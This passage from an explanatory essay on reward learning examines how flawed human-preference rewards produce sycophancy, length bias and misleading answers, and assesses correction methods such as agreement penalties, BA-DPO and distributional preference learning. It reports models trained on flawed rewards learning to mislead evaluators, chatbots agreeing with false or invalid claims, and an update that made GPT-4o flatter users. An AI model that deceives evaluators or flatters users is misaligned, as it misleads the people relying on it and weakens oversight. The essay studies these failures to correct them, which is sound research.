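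When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. It is less clear whether the flaw came from the human judgements or from the reward model's approximation of them. The people who judged the arguments for the first reward model had no time limit, yet training on their judgements still produced a misleading model. The experiments also used small models and narrow tasks, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a modern chatbot.

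### Newer votes and newer models

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much sycophancy comes from raters. They point out that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. They therefore used a language model to judge both how much an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of human judges 92 per cent of the time.

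They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Claims by users | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
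| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, varies between datasets and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which usefully corrects the idea that people simply vote for flattery. But the overall figures look small partly because most pairs in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment were tied. Among pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Training can magnify a preference of that size, as in the flu example, but the researchers did not train any models on these votes, so they could not measure how much of it would carry over into a trained model.

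The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most troubling. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because users of that site judge answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, raters and questions, so the comparison cannot show whether judging answers to one's own prompts caused the result.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models. Sycophancy is avoidable on a test like this, but the study cannot show which differences in training account for the range.

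Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised the rate of sycophancy for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about a different person had little effect. These increases occurred without any new training, so part of the sycophancy that users see depends on how companies deploy a model.

Automated judges can introduce the error without any human votes. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and separately with a rubric that rewarded the opposite of the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9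 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained to show the opposite. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 points. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding rubric can cause the error, but not how often rubrics do.

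### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or distress during annotation changes what raters reward, though nobody has yet demonstrated the resulting error in a trained model. Many raters do paid work under similar conditions, and some may move between comparing chatbot answers and labelling disturbing material, so their judgements could shift in the same direction.

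In this model, the reward function depends on the rater's state, and the votes reflect an average over the states raters were in. As an invented example, suppose rested raters choose an intensely reassuring answer over a measured one half the time, and strained raters choose it 70 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the votes come from strained raters, the reassuring answer wins 58 per cent of comparisons and scores about 0.32 points higher. With more votes collected under the same conditions, its share would still converge on 58 per cent, even if each rater's state is independent of everyone else's.

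Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it. They make no claim about how any particular chatbot was trained, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers. Datasets rarely record how long raters had been working or what they had seen that day. Having the same people judge the same pairs at the start and end of a long shift could settle part of the question.

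### Sorting the errors by cause

These errors look alike in a chatbot, but they have different causes. Three questions help to separate them:

- Would more labels of the same kind remove the error?
- Would better-informed raters remove it?
- Does calling it an error at all require a judgement about what people want?

Unidentifiability is the cause only when the answer to the last question is yes. Strictly speaking, every error involves such a judgement, because even the claim that people want working programs is a normative assumption, though one that nobody disputes. The question is useful for finding judgements on which reasonable people might differ.

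| Error | More labels of the same kind | Better-informed raters | Disputable judgement about what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that raters cannot see | No help | Remove it | Not needed |
| Agreement with false claims | Help if the reward model has learned too broad a rule | Remove much of it | Rarely needed for facts, often for moral claims |
| Length | Help if the reward model has learned too broad a rule | Help if raters mistake length for quality | Needed if raters like long answers |
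| Warmth | No help | Help if raters overlook its costs | Needed |

The misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' study are the clearest case of missing information. More votes from raters limited to three minutes would contain the same mistakes, but people with no time limit had already established the right answers to the reading questions, and a full set of tests exposed the faulty programs. This problem could become severe as models take on work that few people can check. It would still be a problem of finding out what is true, since people already agree on what they want from the answer.

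Trained models agree with false claims for several reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that if a dataset contains many users who are right, raters may have good reason to reward agreement, but the model may still learn to agree in general. More labels would help as long as some of the users are wrong, because the reward model would be trained on more cases in which raters chose a correction. Some raters also don't know that a claim is false, and the crowdworkers who struggled with hard misconceptions would probably have done better with internet access. Other raters know that a claim is false but still prefer the answer that endorses it. Almost everyone would call this a mistake if the claim is about antibiotics, but if it is about who was to blame for a family quarrel, somebody has to make a moral judgement before they can label the claim invalid.

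Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may be more useful. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality. If good answers in the data happened to be long, a reward model could learn to reward length instead of quality, and more votes on short, excellent answers would correct it. If raters skimmed and took length as a sign of care, they would need more time to read. But people also differ in how much explanation they want, and votes from well-informed people with plenty of time would still not show which of these tastes a developer should treat as a bias.

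Warmth depends most on a judgement about what people want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Raters who learned this might choose differently, but they would still have to weigh accuracy against kindness, and two people with the same facts could weigh them differently. Strain among raters raises a similar difficulty. Most people would trust a rested rater over an exhausted one to check a calculation, but a distressed rater may understand better what a distressed user needs to hear.

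The GPT-4o update combined several of these causes. Users who gave a thumbs-up to an answer that encouraged an impulsive decision did not yet know how the decision would turn out, so later feedback might have corrected some of their votes. But other users may have enjoyed the flattery and kept enjoying it. More thumbs data would have measured their enjoyment more precisely, and they needed no further information to know that they liked it. To call the flattery a fault in those cases, OpenAI had to rely on the Model Spec, its own account of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

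## Can such errors be corrected without assuming what people want?

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Researchers have proposed other ways to correct a reward, using statistics about the raters, changes to the training formula or automatic checks. Each relies on some assumption about what people want, though some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

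### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when training amplifies sycophancy, also derived a correction for it. They require that on prompts where the user states a false belief, the trained model agrees no more often than the starting model did. Many models would meet this condition. They choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced, which keeps as much as possible of whatever else the raters taught it. They prove that there is exactly one such model and that a developer can get it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

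corrected score = score − λ × g,

where g is 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other answer. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/t) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here t is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of e^(t × score) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

If every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0, λ is 1, and the penalty exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The penalty is smaller when a few corrections score very highly. In the earlier example, nine out of ten corrections scored 0 and the tenth scored 5. At t = 0.1 the penalty is 0.37, less than the 0.5-point difference between the average scores. Once t passes about 0.3, the penalty is zero because training then reduces agreement even without a penalty.

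Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with this penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. This supports the general idea but doesn't establish the derived penalty's main advantage, which is that it should preserve more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty would. Working out a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. Agreement then can't rise on average, though it can still rise on some prompts. The penalty is meant only to prevent an increase, so a model that began by agreeing with 20 per cent of false claims may still agree with 20 per cent afterwards.

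The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement with the user. A developer could use a language model as a judge or train a small network. But users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can endorse a view through what it emphasises. The model being trained may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because a mistake can greatly change the model's answers. Suppose the developer wrongly lists a true belief as false, and the reward model gives equal scores to agreeing and disagreeing with it. With β at 0.05, a penalty of 0.405 for agreeing divides the odds of agreement by about 3,300. A model that rightly agreed 90 per cent of the time would then agree about 0.3 per cent of the time.

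Even for claims that a medical reference can settle, the penalty rests on the normative assumption that endorsing a false belief is an error even if the user enjoys the endorsement. For moral claims, whoever builds the list also has to take a moral position.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A developer can give less weight to unreliable raters instead of penalising certain answers. Companies often test raters on questions with known answers, but such questions are expensive to prepare and don't exist for every task. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from the votes themselves and a record of who cast each one. It assumes Boltzmann rationality but gives each rater a separate k between −1 and 1, where a negative k means the rater tends to pick the worse answer.

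The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating each rater's k from the current scores and re-estimating the scores from those k values. Raters who click at random lose their influence, and the votes of raters with a negative k count in reverse. Shejole and colleagues report that the algorithm beat earlier methods on real and simulated data, and that it still performed well when many raters were spammers.

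The method fits only one reward function, so it assumes all the raters want the same thing. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper on a similar method, says its method can recover the ratio of two raters' reliabilities "given shared utilities". Suppose Ann prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and Ben prefers it 60 per cent of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 0.4, so if both want the same thing, Ann is about two and a half times as reliable. If they want different things, Ben may be just as careful as Ann but see less difference between the answers.

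Votes can't determine the scale of k and the scores separately, so Shejole and colleagues fix the overall size of the scores. This still allows every score and every k to be multiplied by −1, which leaves the predicted votes unchanged but turns every reliable rater into an adversary. Ruling out this reversal requires assuming that most raters are trying to choose the better answer.

That assumption is reasonable until most of the raters share a bias. Suppose nine people without medical training choose the agreeable answer about flu 60 per cent of the time, and a doctor chooses it 10 per cent of the time. On these votes alone, two accounts fit perfectly:

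| Account | Lead of the agreeable answer | The nine raters' k | The doctor's k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is an adversary | 2.2 | 0.18 | −1 |
| The nine raters lean the wrong way | −2.2 | −0.18 | 1 |

A developer who assumes that most raters are reliable will pick the first account and count the doctor's votes in reverse. Votes on ordinary questions would show that the doctor isn't an adversary, but not that the other nine are wrong about flu.

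### Declaring an attribute to be a bias

*BA-DPO*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, allows for biases that the raters share. The developer first declares an attribute that should not affect the votes, such as length or the kind of name in a signature. DPO then runs as usual, except that each rater j also has a bias, θ_j, towards answers with that attribute:

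P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_j × (d(A) − d(B))),

where d is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that lacks it. Training adjusts the biases and the language model together.

This discounts votes that the bias can explain. At the start of training, an ordinary vote has a weight of 0.5. If a rater's θ is 1, a vote for an answer with the attribute over one without it has a weight of 0.27, and the opposite vote has a weight of 0.73.

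To test the method on a known bias, the researchers signed the answers in a public dataset with first names that suggested a gender (woman or man) and a race (Black or white). They then simulated 60 raters who on average favoured women's names and Black names. They also used MultiPref, a dataset of votes by 227 real people, who tended to prefer longer answers. The table shows the results for two language models, with the version of the method that treats all raters as sharing one bias.

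| What the researchers measured | Size of model (parameters) | Before training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of signing with a woman's name | 0.5 billion | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| | 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Probability of signing with a Black name | 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| | 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length of answers, in tokens (words or word fragments) | 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 341 |
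| | 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed most of the shift towards the favoured names. After the researchers stripped out the signatures, a separate reward model rated its answers about as highly as DPO's. This is good evidence that the method works when the developer knows what the bias is and the raters behave as the formula assumes.

The result for length is harder to interpret, because longer answers are sometimes better and nobody knows how much of the raters' preference for them was a mistake. BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added. The researchers also checked how well each trained model's implicit reward predicted new votes. For the smaller model, DPO's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs, and BA-DPO cut this gap to 2 points. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign that the bias has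 gone, but this interpretation assumes that the preference for length is a bias. If raters have good reasons to prefer long answers, an accurate reward model should predict their votes better when length differs.

Since votes can't be used to separate a shared bias from quality, the researchers have to decide how to treat the raters' average bias. By default, they assign it to the bias terms, and the attribute stays about as common in the trained model's output as it was in the starting model's. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal numbers of women's and men's names. The researchers call this choice "a normative decision", which the labels do not determine. They also suggest estimating the average bias from a few raters known to be unbiased, but somebody still has to decide which raters are unbiased.

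To use the method against sycophancy, a developer could declare agreement with the user to be the attribute, but that would also discount votes for responses that agree with users who are right. Declaring only agreement with false beliefs avoids this problem but requires the same list of false beliefs as the agreement penalty.

### Measuring disagreement

Developers don't have to name a bias in advance to discover that raters disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study votes that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's income, their instructions or a lapse of attention. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college and asks its customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income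 students in the United States pay for college. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students but much worse for those who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes on every pair of answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against each of the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 per cent of the votes against each rival. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B receives the highest score even though most raters prefer A. If the developers had left out C, A would have scored higher than B. Raters can also exploit the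 rule. If the majority pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the network predicts an average, μ, and a spread, s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two answers have averages of 0 and −2 and both have a spread of 0.5, the first wins 99.8 per cent of the time. If the first has a spread of 3, it wins only 74 per cent of the time, but it also wins 26 per cent of the time against an answer with an average of 2. An answer that often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones is therefore probably one that raters disagree about, and the network learns to give it a large spread.

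They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The network was not given the instruction used for each vote. In models trained on only one kind of vote, the answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent (helpfulness) or 77 per cent (harmlessness) of the variation in scores. With both kinds combined, the figure fell to 53 per cent, correctly indicating a conflict between the two instructions.

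Developers can also use the spread to be cautious, judging each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of vote scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

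The spread of scores doesn't reveal a bias that every rater shares. The spread measures how scores vary from one hidden context to another, so if all raters add the same bonus, b, to any answer that agrees with the user, the answer's average rises by b and its spread stays the same. If some raters add a larger bonus than others, the spread will reflect those differences, but not the part of the bonus they have in common.

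*BA-DPO* illustrates the problem in an experiment with a different method, Group-DRO, which gives extra weight to groups of raters that the model fits poorly. Group-DRO removed only 4 to 18 per cent of the shift towards the favoured names. For women's names, all the groups had the same bias, so the method had little disagreement to use.

Caution can even favour the shared error. Suppose everyone mildly likes the agreeable but false answer about flu, which has an average score of 0.4 and a spread of 0.5. Raters disagree more about the blunt answer, which has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 1.5. The lowest 1 per cent of scores fall below about −0.8 for the agreeable answer and −2.9 for the blunt one, so a cautious developer who compares these low scores picks the false answer despite its lower average. This caution rests on the normative assumption that disagreement is a reason to avoid an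 answer, which works well for instructions on making weapons but badly for unwelcome truths.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to misspecification and instruct raters to choose in the way the model assumes. In Knox and colleagues' delivery van example, if the algorithm assumes that raters compare the total rewards in two clips, a trainer could tell them to add up the money the van made and lost in each clip and choose the larger total. The instruction changes how raters turn their preferences into choices without having to change the preferences.

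This makes sense when everyone knows the payoffs and the only uncertainty is how people compare them. An instruction to chatbot raters is more likely to include a view about what they should value. "Read both answers to the end" is harmless, but "Ignore the tone and reward accuracy" makes the normative assumption that tone doesn't matter, so the raters' votes will reflect the developer's view as well as their own.

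Trainers can check whether raters have learned the rule only on examples where the trainers already know the right choice. People also can't easily correct for an influence they haven't noticed, such as the effect of table position on the shoppers' choice of stockings. A rater who tries to ignore tone may still find the warmer answer more convincing.

### Checking outcomes instead of asking people

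For some tasks, developers can do without raters. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run tests on code or verify each step of a formal proof. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, the check was badly specified, whereas a bias in a reward learned from votes reflects the raters. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less often when trained with automatic checks.

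A check covers only what somebody designed it to cover. Even a full set of tests may not show whether other programmers can understand the code. Using the check as a reward also assumes that the user wants whatever passes it. That is usually true when somebody asks for a sum. But a student who asks for help with the same sum as homework may learn more from a hint, and rewarding correct final answers would teach a model to give the solution.

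Many requests have no outcome that a program can check. Nobody can write a test for whether a letter of condolence is kind enough, or whether a person should leave a secure job for a more interesting one. For other requests, a program can check only part of the answer. A developer could check an answer's claims about antibiotics but would still need human judgement, or written principles, to decide how gently the model should correct the user.

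### Reading the rater's mind

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns behaviour seen from outside, so looking inside people might help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this with their poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she wants to please him by losing. They write a short program for each possibility. In the first, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the programs can see which Alice wants the money.

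But that reader relies on the names in the programs. Suppose someone replaces the name of the estimate in the second program with the letter x. The program now works out x from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below one half. Alice is trying to lose if x stands for the chance that she wins, and trying to win if it stands for the chance that Bob wins, but the program is the same in both cases. A brain has no names written on its parts, so even with a complete record of its workings, somebody would have to say which part represents a belief and which a preference.

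An investigator could work out the names by comparing x with what happens over many hands. If x is high whenever Alice holds the better cards, it probably represents her chance of winning. This assumes that her beliefs are roughly accurate, which is reasonable unless Bob bluffs well. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, in practice, we could learn what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she already knows Bob's cards. But they think that anyone who interprets behaviour this way is already making many normative assumptions.

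Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, restates his view that a preference is always an interpretation. One can reject this view and still accept the point about labels. Suppose a brain scan revealed a circuit that responds to flattery and pushes a rater towards the agreeable answer. The scan would prove that flattery influenced the vote, but not whether the circuit is part of what the rater wants or a weakness they would like to be rid of. Asking the rater would help only if we assume that their answer is the right guide.

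### How controversial are the assumptions?

The assumptions needed to correct such errors are weak in many cases. Nobody needs a theory of human values to decide that a chatbot shouldn't prefer one signature to another or tell people to treat flu with antibiotics. Armstrong and Mindermann are themselves hopeful that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. But each assumption also has cases where people would reasonably object to it.

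| Remedy | What it assumes | Few would object | Many might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Endorsing a false belief is an error | Antibiotics and flu | Blame for a family quarrel |
| Estimating reliability | Raters want the same thing and most choose well | Finding people who click at random | Political and religious questions |
| BA-DPO | The declared attribute is not part of quality | Names in signatures | Length or warmth |
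| Cautious scoring | Disagreement is a reason to avoid an answer | Instructions for making weapons | Unwelcome medical facts |
| Instructing raters | The instructions describe what matters | Reading both answers to the end | Ignoring tone |
| Automatic checks | The user wants whatever passes the check | Adding up a bill | Help with homework |

People who accept a principle may also disagree about numbers. Most would agree that a model should not favour one group's names, but a developer who sets a target has to choose whether each group's names should appear equally often, in proportion to the group's share of the population, or at some other rate. Many people think chatbots write too much, but they would not all cut the same number of words.

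Developers have to think of even an uncontroversial assumption before they can use it, and BA-DPO leaves any bias they don't declare in the trained model. Correcting one bias can also make another worse. The BA-DPO paper reports a test of R-DPO, an earlier method that targets only length, at the strength its inventors recommended. The smaller model's answers shrank to an average of 138 tokens, less than half their length before training. But the share of answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points, which the raters also favoured, rose to 70 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before training and 62 per cent after ordinary DPO.
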